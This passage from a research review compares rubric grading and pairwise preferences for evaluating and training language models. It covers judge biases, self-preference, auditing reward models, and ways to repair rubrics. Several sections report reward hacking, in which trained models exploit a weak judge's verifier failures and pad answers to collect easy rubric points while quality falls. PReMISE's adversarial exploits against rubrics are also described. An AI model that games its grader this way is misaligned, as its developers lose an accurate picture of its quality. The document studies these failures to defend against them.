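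When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the right verdict was a tie. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of these cases, depending on the judge, while direct comparison produced a tie in 2% to 7%. When one answer broke an instruction, both methods usually identified the better answer. When the researchers then made the faulty answer more assertive, separate scores stayed about as accurate, but direct comparison became much less accurate, especially when the faulty answer broke only one or two of the three instructions.

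These findings are compatible with JudgmentBench if comparing two answers makes judges more sensitive to any difference between them. That sensitivity helps when the answers differ in quality, or in something that happens to accompany quality, as length did in the original legal drafts, but it hurts when the difference is irrelevant or makes the worse answer look better.

Tripathi and colleagues showed that this sensitivity also affects rankings. When they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on separate scores.

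### Do rubrics prevent bias in LLM judges?

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no preference for longer answers when language models graded with rubrics. Six configurations of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT's, but the two models averaged 0.875 and 0.868 out of 1.

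Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Lin attributes this to completeness, since an answer that covers more of the rubric is usually longer. Length and score can therefore be related without any length bias, and the same could be true of some of the lawyers' preferences.

Lin also found no self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own answers or those of related models. The GPT judges scored Claude's answers 0.012 higher than GPT's, and the Claude judges scored them 0.003 higher.

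These results depended heavily on the official answers that came with most of the questions. When Lin removed the detailed criteria from 12 of the questions but kept any official answer, the judges' reliability was almost unchanged, at 0.888 compared with 0.880. When Lin removed the official answers too, it fell to 0.628. Legal drafting rarely has an official answer. The closest equivalent in the study was essay writing, where the six sets of answers scored within 0.04 of one another however much guidance the judges had.

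The study included no pairwise comparisons and no human markers. It shows that language models can apply some rubrics consistently, but not whether they order work better with rubrics than by pairwise comparison.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference under rubric grading. They had 12 models judge one another's work, including coding problems where each test that a program had to pass became a criterion, so the researchers knew which criteria each answer had failed. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed in its own code as in code by unrelated models. This verifier failure occurred even though the criteria left nothing to interpret.

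Part of this gap could arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to credit its own failures in each of the three difficulty groups with data for it.

The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, measured against a panel of models. The Llama and Claude judges showed no self-preference there. Lin's test may have missed self-preference because it included only two model families and most answers scored close to full marks, which left little room for inflated scores.

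Rubrics still reduced self-preference compared with pairwise judging. Pombal and colleagues gave nine open models the same criteria for formatting tasks and varied only whether the models marked each criterion or compared two answers. Self-preference was significantly worse when they compared answers. The researchers suggest that a model can recognize its own answer more easily beside another one.

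### Comparing drafts or judging them as a whole

JudgmentBench's preference task differed from its rubric task in two ways: lawyers saw two drafts together, and they judged without a list of criteria. Either difference could have helped them recover the intended order. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask one group of lawyers to give each draft a single overall rating and another group to compare drafts using the rubric.

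Other studies have used the same criteria for both methods, with mixed results. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts who judged paintings on the same qualities agreed more when comparing the paintings than when scoring them. But *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a test on American exams in which an LLM judge that compared answers using a rubric did only as well as one that scored each answer separately with the rubric. If that also holds for lawyers, the advantage of comparison in JudgmentBench may have come mainly from letting them judge without those particular rubrics.

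## What happens to quality and errors that no criterion names?

The lawyers who compared drafts in JudgmentBench could respond to anything they noticed, while those who used a rubric could score only what it listed. Which method is safer depends on the fault. Suppose two chatbot replies recommend isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, and neither asks whether the patient might be pregnant. A physician comparing them still has to choose one, so the recorded preference contains no penalty for the omission. If the rubric includes "asks about pregnancy", both replies lose those points.

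Suppose one reply also suggests taking vitamin A supplements, which can add to the drug's toxic effects. If the rubric's author didn't think to include a criterion for this, the reply loses no points. A physician comparing the two replies may notice the bad advice and choose the other one.

| Fault | Effect on rubric scores | Effect on a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers omit something that a criterion requires | Both lose points | None |
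| Only one answer omits it | That answer loses points | Counts against that answer if the expert notices |
| One answer has a fault that no criterion names | None | Counts against that answer if the expert notices |
| Both answers have the same fault and no criterion names it | None | None |

A rubric's advantage over pairwise comparison in catching omissions that answers share is smaller in training than in evaluation. Because GRPO scores answers relative to their group, the model learns nothing from a criterion about asking whether the patient is pregnant if all 16 answers in a group fail to ask. If the model asks 5% of the time, 56% of groups ($1-0.95^{16}$) will have at least one answer that asks. Only 9.5% of pairs (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) would differ in this way, so experts' comparisons would give a reward model few examples showing that the question matters.

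### Do judges notice omissions?

Evidence that experts notice omissions when they compare answers is mostly indirect. In McMahon and Jones's study, the pupil who left the open question blank ranked low, which suggests that the teachers noticed a whole missing section, though a missing sentence is harder to spot. In the 1999 study of medical interviews, examiners rated practising doctors highest despite their low checklist scores. The examiners may have overlooked the missing items or decided that they didn't matter, and they were not comparing candidates. Length may also hide omissions, since the lawyers in JudgmentBench often preferred a weaker draft once it was the longer one.

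None of these studies removed one important point from an answer to see whether judges would notice. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) ran a similar test on LLM judges, but gave them a criterion that named the missing point. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training, deleting everything that met the criterion but leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had originally credited, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general remarks, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%.

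In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. A criterion written in advance therefore catches an omission only if the judge applies it correctly.

### How training exploits a judge's mistakes

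In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied verifier failures separately from weaknesses in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) and another a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

The researchers checked both judges against a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

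Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge credited now but not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. If an answer gains credit for criteria worth 20 points and all three members reject criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
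|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credit. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem was not limited to a small model. On HealthBench, which the team used as an outside check, the score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, although the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the model finished at 0.316.

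Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 incorrect credits. The examples below apply their categories to the paracetamol question.

| Verifier failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a liver warning and a list of symptoms, but the answer gives only the warning |
| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires the answer to ask about other medicines, but it only says that medicines can interact |
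| Matching the criterion too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires the correct maximum dose, but the answer only discusses dosing in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria might therefore help with either judge.

The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, about the same as the strong judge. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The gap is small, but those answers came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against the weak judge. A judge can be fairly accurate on ordinary answers and still have weaknesses that training exploits.

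The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could use this peak to decide when to stop training, though it wouldn't identify which criteria the judge misapplied.

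### The same judges with and without the rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out important faults. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the base model, which is the same model before training.

The panel of three language models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The two methods produced opposite majority verdicts on 312 of the 432 prompts where neither resulted in a tie.

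The panel's average scores without the rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% was on criteria for correct content or avoiding faults. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for containing something, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for correctness and avoiding faults.

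Answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Answers that met more of the criteria rewarding added content tended to make more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of their claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria they met (−0.01). This suggests that the extra errors came mainly from making more claims.

The judges without rubrics were language models prompted to score the five named qualities before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. In effect, they had a short general rubric that covered faults the detailed rubrics mostly omitted, so they were not comparable to experts giving a free holistic judgment. Their verdict shows that the detailed rubrics left out things someone could have written down, which is not evidence of tacit knowledge. Physicians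 might also have cared more about completeness and less about length.

The rubrics came from RubricHub, which uses language models to generate criteria from reference answers. Experts might have included more penalties for errors and padding. The team repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and criteria about correctness and avoiding faults made up 22.5% of the weight. The reversal was weaker there. Among 718 prompts without ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% when given the rubrics and the base model on 57% without them. The overall score fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. But the model had trained on RubricHub, so this result doesn't show what training on physicians' rubrics would do.

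Using a stronger judge reduced the damage. The overall score GPT-5.4 gave the medical model fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the score fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### When easy points make up for a critical mistake

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also says that training can raise rubric scores while making answers worse. But it attributes much of this to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a critical mistake with easy points, as Answer B did in the paracetamol example.

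After Qwen3-4B was trained on RubricHub's medical rubrics, its HealthBench coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage uses the conversation-specific criteria, and appropriateness uses the physicians' consensus criteria. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which required the reply not to bury its referral to a doctor in other text.

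Before training, the team had edited the base model's answers to 300 medical cases to see which changes affected the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the size of the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning. Adding a needless high-risk test made almost no difference (+0.3) because no criterion penalized it.

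Their remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

$$R=\frac{W_1g_1+W_2g_2+\cdots+W_Kg_K}{W_1+W_2+\cdots+W_K}$$

Here $W_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in group $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets all the criteria in the group and 0 otherwise. An answer meets a criterion with negative points by avoiding the fault it describes.

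Suppose the paracetamol criteria are split into two groups. The first, worth 9 points, contains the correct dose and the unsafe combination. The second, worth 5, contains the liver warning and the question about other medicines. Answer A gets 9/14. Answer B gets 0, because its dangerous advice cancels the credit for the dose in the first group, and it misses the second group's points by never asking about other medicines.

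The grouping can change a score substantially. If the liver warning moved into the first group, Answer A would get only 2/14 because it lacks that warning. The rubric would then penalize a missing warning as heavily as a dangerous recommendation.

ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which describes a fault that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. These clauses add some criteria missing from the original list. The team compared ProRubric with several other ways of using the same rubrics.

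| Reward used in medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall rating based on the full rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
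| ProRubric plus the criterion on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria helped even when their wording stayed the same, which supports the claim that addition causes part of the problem. Giving critical criteria more weight did not help. A judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating did as well as ProRubric, so a developer might avoid much of the problem without designing groups.

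But the results also support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics lacked important criteria. Adding a criterion for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the person asking raised appropriateness by 8.2 points with the ordinary weighted sum, compared with 10.8 points for ProRubric. Part of the 8.2-point gain may reflect training toward the test, since the new criterion resembles what the consensus criteria measure.

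None of these versions came close to the base model's appropriateness. ProRubric stops a strong result on one criterion from offsetting a weak one in the same group, but it still adds the group scores together, so extra material can earn more points. Answers from the model trained with it averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

The size of the fall also depends on which model judges it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores in the table, and its agreement with physicians on HealthBench was 0.62, close to an average physician's 0.65. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell less, from 78.0 to 69.8.

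When two LLM judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the base model in medicine. They disagreed in science, and both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. Adding up criterion scores may do more harm in medicine because one wrong decision can outweigh many useful details.

### Repairing the rubric

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing and vague criteria before training begins. In one of its examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

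The RubricArmor method has a language model write a deliberately flawed answer that meets every criterion. A second model confirms that the flaw is real and serious, and another model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the change only if the flawed answer loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

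The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. With rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the question, the better answer scored higher 70.1% of the time on average, counting ties as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, and the best competing method reached 74.0%. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

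Writing out the flawed answers was important. When the model only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7%. The practitioners in *Who Validates the Validators?* also discovered new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output.

The repaired rubrics also helped in training. Across three small models and five measures, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with directly written rubrics and 24.3% with RubricArmor. But language models find and confirm all the flaws, so a mistake they miss will remain, and a false alarm can add a bad criterion to the rubric. Another method, OnlineRubrics, looks for new criteria during training by comparing answers.

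Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, mainly addresses the problem of judges giving credit for content that is missing from the answer. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. In the stent example, a judge might wrongly give the answer 1 for meeting the criterion, but if the judge also gave it 0 for containing the required question, the answer would get no credit.

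MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria during training. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a change only if the judge then agrees more closely with a reference panel and the underlying requirement stays the same. These revisions clarify existing criteria but don't add missing ones. Separate checks on the whole answer limit the reward for unsupported claims and reduce it for padding. These checks can catch some faults that no criterion names.

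Qwen3-4B trained with MetaRubric reached 78.4% accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, compared with 72.4% when trained with ordinary GRPO. Its accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult conversations, was 13.0, compared with 10.6. Dr. GRPO, a different training algorithm, reached 76.6% on PubMedQA and 13.3 on HealthBench-Hard without MetaRubric's changes to the rubric.

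The revised rubric alone did not explain the gain. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model with the final rubric from the start, it scored only 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, up from 8.8 before training. They suggest that the revisions work because each one addresses the mistakes the model is making at the time. But they ran each version only once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

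## How far can each kind of judgment be inspected and audited?

Fan and Yoon could trace the stent mistake to one criterion because they had the rubric, the answer and the judge's verdict on each item. A hospital deciding whether to trust a score, or a student appealing a grade, needs a similar record. An auditor can examine what the experts wanted, whether the judge applied it correctly, and how the parts became a single score.

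| Audit question | Rubric | Reward model trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| What did the experts ask for? | The criteria state it | The instructions and the experts' choices give clues, but no reasons |
| Did the judge apply it correctly? | A reviewer can check each verdict against the answer | A second expert can repeat a comparison, but new answers have no expert verdict to check |
| How did the parts become a score? | The weights and the formula show it | The model's internal calculations determine it |

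A reviewer who disputes the 7 out of 10 for Answer A in the paracetamol example can argue that the missing liver warning deserves a deduction of more than 3 points, or check whether the answer includes a question about other medicines.

If a reward model scores Answer A above Answer B, the reviewer learns the model's estimate of how likely experts are to prefer A, but not how much the liver warning affected that estimate. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) calls such reward functions "expressive but opaque" and warns that developers may have to finish training a system to find out whether the reward matches what people wanted.

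The reviewer can still experiment by adding a liver warning to Answer A and scoring it again, then replacing the warning with three headings and scoring it once more. If the warning raised the score by 0.1 and the headings raised it by 0.6, the reward model would clearly have a problem, but the reviewer wouldn't know which of the experts' comparisons had caused it.

Rubric weights can also mislead a reviewer, even when the sum is correct. If a share $p$ of answers meets a criterion worth $w$ points, the standard deviation of the points it awards is:

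$$w\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

To see which rubric criteria do the most to separate answers, a reviewer needs the verdicts on many answers as well as the list of weights. For example, a 5-point criterion that 95% of answers meet has a standard deviation of 1.09 points, while a 3-point criterion that half of them meet has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 3-point criterion therefore separates the answers more, although its lower weight makes it look less important.

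### Do the scores follow from the criteria?

A readable rubric doesn't prove that the marker used it. *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement* (Gray, Lindsay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which many teachers used written criteria inconsistently and often relied on holistic judgment. A teacher could decide that an essay deserves a B and then choose criterion scores that add up to a B. The completed rubric would look the same as if the teacher had scored each criterion first.

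A marker's overall impression can also affect the separate scores without the marker intending it, which assessment researchers call a halo effect. It typically arises when one person gives the same work several scores, for example for content, organization and language (Eckes and Jin, 2022). A marker influenced by it tends to give similar scores on criteria that are supposed to measure different things.

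A good writer may be strong in every respect, so similar scores across different qualities are not enough to show a halo effect. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015), in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, tried to separate real links between qualities from links that the markers had created. They found evidence of marker-created links when markers gave one essay several scores. At best, the scores for expository essays distinguished two underlying qualities, so a longer list of scores would give a misleading impression of detail.

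A measure called effective dimensionality shows how much detail a set of scores really contains. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, use it to audit rubrics for LLM judges:

$$D=e^{-(p_1\ln p_1+p_2\ln p_2+\cdots+p_n\ln p_n)}$$

Each $p$ is the share of the variation in scores that lies along one independent direction. If four criteria vary independently and equally, each share is 25% and $D$ is 4. If every pair of criteria correlates at 0.8, one direction accounts for 85% of the variation and the other three for 5% each. $D$ falls to 1.8, so the four scores contain less information than two independent scores would. A low $D$ can come from a halo effect or from qualities that really occur together.

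An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing one quality and keeping the rest the same. Jansen and colleagues varied the spelling errors in four essays by learners of English and had 51 trainee teachers assess them. The errors lowered the teachers' judgments of almost every other quality. In a second study, teachers who had been warned about this bias showed less of it.

The layout of a rubric may also affect the scores. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied the marking of stories in a large testing programme, where the rubric was a grid with matching levels for each criterion. They found that the grid encouraged a pattern of scores that researchers would usually attribute to a halo effect. Better training for markers might not fix a problem caused by the rubric's layout.

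Halo effects are not inevitable. In *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment*, five specially trained raters used a four-criterion rubric to mark essays on two topics, and only one rater showed signs of a halo effect. Five raters are too few to show how common halo effects are, but the result suggests that an auditor should test for them instead of assuming them.

An LLM judge that marks one criterion at a time can't copy its verdict from one to the next. It can still misapply a criterion, and because it reads the whole answer each time, a confident tone could influence every verdict.

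Experts often disagree when they apply the same criteria, as the lawyers in JudgmentBench and the examiners in Dankbaar and colleagues' study did. If an auditor asks a second expert to re-mark a sample, some scores will change even if the first expert was careful. But the rubric shows which criteria they disagree about, so its author can reword them.

### What an audit of rubrics found

Roy and colleagues at Amazon argue that an audit should examine a rubric together with the judge that uses it. Even with a reasonable-sounding rubric, such as one calling for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply to a customer, the judge might give a high score to a fluent reply with the wrong return period, such as 60 days when the shop allows 30.

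PReMISE checks general rubrics, which apply to many different prompts, in four ways:

- **Structure:** Three language models check whether each criterion measures one thing, contradicts itself, has clear limits, and is specific enough for a judge to apply using the material provided.
- **Reliability:** The audit measures whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether rewording a criterion changes the scores.
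- **Fit to preferences:** The audit tests whether the rubric helps a judge predict which answer people chose. It also checks how often the criteria apply and how many independent qualities they measure.
- **Resistance to manipulation:** One model writes responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. If the judge gives a response at least 7 out of 10, another model decides whether it is a real exploit.

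PReMISE applied these checks to rubrics from six automatic methods, using four sets of preference data. Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and PReMISE's own method derive criteria from preferences, while AgentEval starts from a task description. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A verdict counts as unstable if at least one of five repeated runs differs from the majority.

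| Rubric source | Agreement between LLM judges | Unstable verdicts | Successful attacks | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 0.56 | 37.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 25.9% | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 34.6% | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 0.53 | 26.3% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
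| PReMISE, repaired against attacks | 0.52 | 27.4% | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| PReMISE, repaired to fit preferences | 0.50 | 24.1% | 43.2% | 68.6% |

No source did best on every measure. Judges agreed fairly well when using the Inverse Constitutional AI rubrics, but more than half of the attacks on those rubrics succeeded. They agreed much less when using Auto-Rubric, which was among the hardest to exploit. Judges can therefore agree on a score because the same attack fools all of them. Another weakness of Auto-Rubric was that a typical criterion applied to only 3% of prompts in the dataset where the team measured this.

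Developers can use the results of an audit to repair a rubric. To make rubrics harder to exploit, the team had a language model propose changes such as limiting when a criterion applies, capping its score, or listing what should not earn credit. They accepted a change only if it reduced successful attacks without lowering agreement too much. To improve the fit to preferences, they kept only criteria that usually favoured the answer people had chosen. Each repair mainly helped with the problem it targeted.

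Roy and colleagues suggest that PReMISE's detailed criteria were easier to attack than some vaguer ones because they gave the attacker a precise target. That can't be the whole explanation, since the short, general rubrics from Inverse Constitutional AI were the easiest to exploit.

Language models did almost all the judging in this audit, so the agreement figures don't show whether experts would agree. Three people reviewed cases that a model had flagged as exploits, and at least two of them confirmed the exploit in 72.7% of those cases. Some "successful attacks" were therefore probably acceptable responses, though a stronger attacker might also have found more real exploits. All the rubrics were general and machine-generated, so the results may not apply to criteria that physicians write for a single conversation.

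### Finding readable reasons in preference data

Preferences can also be made easier to inspect by deriving written principles from them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) takes a list of choices people have already made and looks for a short set of principles that would reproduce those choices. This reverses constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers according to written principles, known as a constitution.

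A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and records which answer it favours, or that it isn't relevant. A principle that favours the chosen answer in 60 pairs and the rejected one in 40 has a net score of 20. The method drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, and the highest-scoring of the rest form the constitution.

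To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues gave it to an LLM judge and counted how many of the original choices the judge reproduced. A judge that already shares people's tastes could do well on this test while ignoring the constitution, so they also reversed every choice in a set of human preferences. On a small test set, the judge matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one.

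The method can also reveal biases. On LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena), a website where users compare chatbots, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched users' choices in 57.1% of the cases where it applied, and the principle of preferring a numbered list matched 62.3%.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start from the differences between answers instead of asking a language model to guess the reasons for a preference. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to describe these differences using 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. A language model then writes a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five examples. The team keeps the description only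 if it predicts where the feature appears in other pairs.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. Across seven datasets, the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a conventional reward model did. A readable summary can therefore explain much, but far from all, of what a reward model can predict.

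Some of the results matter for auditing models trained on this data. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and users often preferred harmful answers to appropriate refusals. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who combined the two datasets would train a model on conflicting preferences about safety.

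The method also showed which comparisons were responsible, so the researchers could correct them. They reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and the model's other abilities did not clearly change. An auditor can therefore contest preference data, though this correction replaced what the users chose with what the researchers thought the users should have chosen.

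Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences people express in it. Before paying anyone to compare answers, an auditor can therefore check whether the answers in each pair differ in the qualities that matter.

### When the extracted reason is wrong

A principle can reproduce people's choices without being the reason for them. If the longer answer in every pair is also the only one that warns about liver damage, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the answer with a liver warning" fit the choices equally well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data and that their method can't show which principles people used.

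A feature can also mean something different outside its original context. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Dislike of environmentalism seems an unlikely reason, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to penalize sustainability in answers where it matters.

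People's own explanations offer a partial check. Some annotators in that dataset wrote down why they preferred an answer. An LLM judge found that the explanation matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. But written explanations can be mistaken, as the shoppers' were in the stockings study.

These methods may have particular trouble with expert preferences. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because their numerical representations of text are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. If a physician rejects a reply because its dose is ten times too high, the method might instead detect that the reply was less direct or had fewer headings, and produce a plausible explanation that leaves out the medical reason.

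A reward model may also have learned only some of the patterns in the data, so explaining the data doesn't fully explain the model. Other researchers look inside the model. *SparseRM* (2025) examined the ten internal features most closely linked to preferences about truthful answers in a version of Google's Gemma model. Four concerned whether statements were correct, but another responded to concluding or summarizing statements. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a search for the features that most raised or lowered the reward in a model with 7 billion parameters. An auditor can confirm that a feature affects the reward by changing the feature and scoring the answer again.

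### Recording uncertainty and disagreement

Comparative judgment raises similar concerns in schools and universities, where a student may see only a final rank based on many examiners' choices. Gray and colleagues used Bayesian comparative judgment to try to make these rankings easier to inspect. For each pair of scripts, the method starts with an assumption about how likely each is to win and updates it as examiners choose.

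Suppose 4 out of 5 examiners prefer Script A to Script B. If we start by treating every possible level of support for A as equally likely, the estimated chance that the next examiner will choose A is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%, and the probability that most examiners would prefer A is 89%. If 40 out of 50 choose A, support is still 80%, but the two estimates rise to 79% and over 99.9% because the larger group gives much stronger evidence.

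The method combines the uncertainty about all the pairs to estimate how likely each script is to hold each rank. A script might have a 60% chance of being third, a 20% chance of being second and a 20% chance of being fourth. If the grade boundary falls between third and fourth place, the exam board can see that the grade is uncertain.

The method also measures agreement on each pair, so a chief assessor can find and review the most disputed comparisons and change a decision if necessary. If a student appeals, there are specific comparisons to examine. To save time, the method selects the most uncertain pairs for examiners to compare next.

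Researchers routinely calculate standard errors for Bradley–Terry scores, and scale separation reliability depends on them. Gray and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the contrast with older methods when they describe the usual calculation as giving only single estimates. The new method's main advantage for an audit is that it reports uncertainty as a range of possible ranks and shows where the examiners disagreed.

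In the multi-criteria version, examiners decide which script is better on each learning outcome, such as critical thinking or technical skill. The method builds a separate ranking for each outcome and combines them using known weights. A student can then see that their work ranked high for technical skill but low for critical thinking, and a reviewer can check how much each outcome contributed.

This makes the comparisons more like a rubric and brings back some of a rubric's problems. An examiner who likes one script may favour it on every outcome, which is another halo effect. The combined ranking also leaves out any quality that isn't among the outcomes.

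Gray and colleagues tested both versions on officially marked assignments from a postgraduate course at a British university. They report that the rankings were interpretable and defensible when compared with ordinary marking. In discussions, professional markers and assessment experts said the approach could support fairness, trust and auditing. Neither version records why an examiner preferred one script, so a student who wants the reason would still need a written comment.

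## Does a model trained on rubrics turn out better than one trained on preferences?

Being able to audit a score matters less to a developer if training on that score produces a worse model. A fair comparison would have the same experts write rubrics and choose between pairs of answers for the same prompts, then train two copies of a model, one on the rubrics and one on the preferences. None of the studies described here did this. Most compare rubrics written by language models with rewards from other language models, so they are weak evidence about which method makes better use of experts, although they are good evidence that rubrics can work in training.

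### Rubrics against plain ratings

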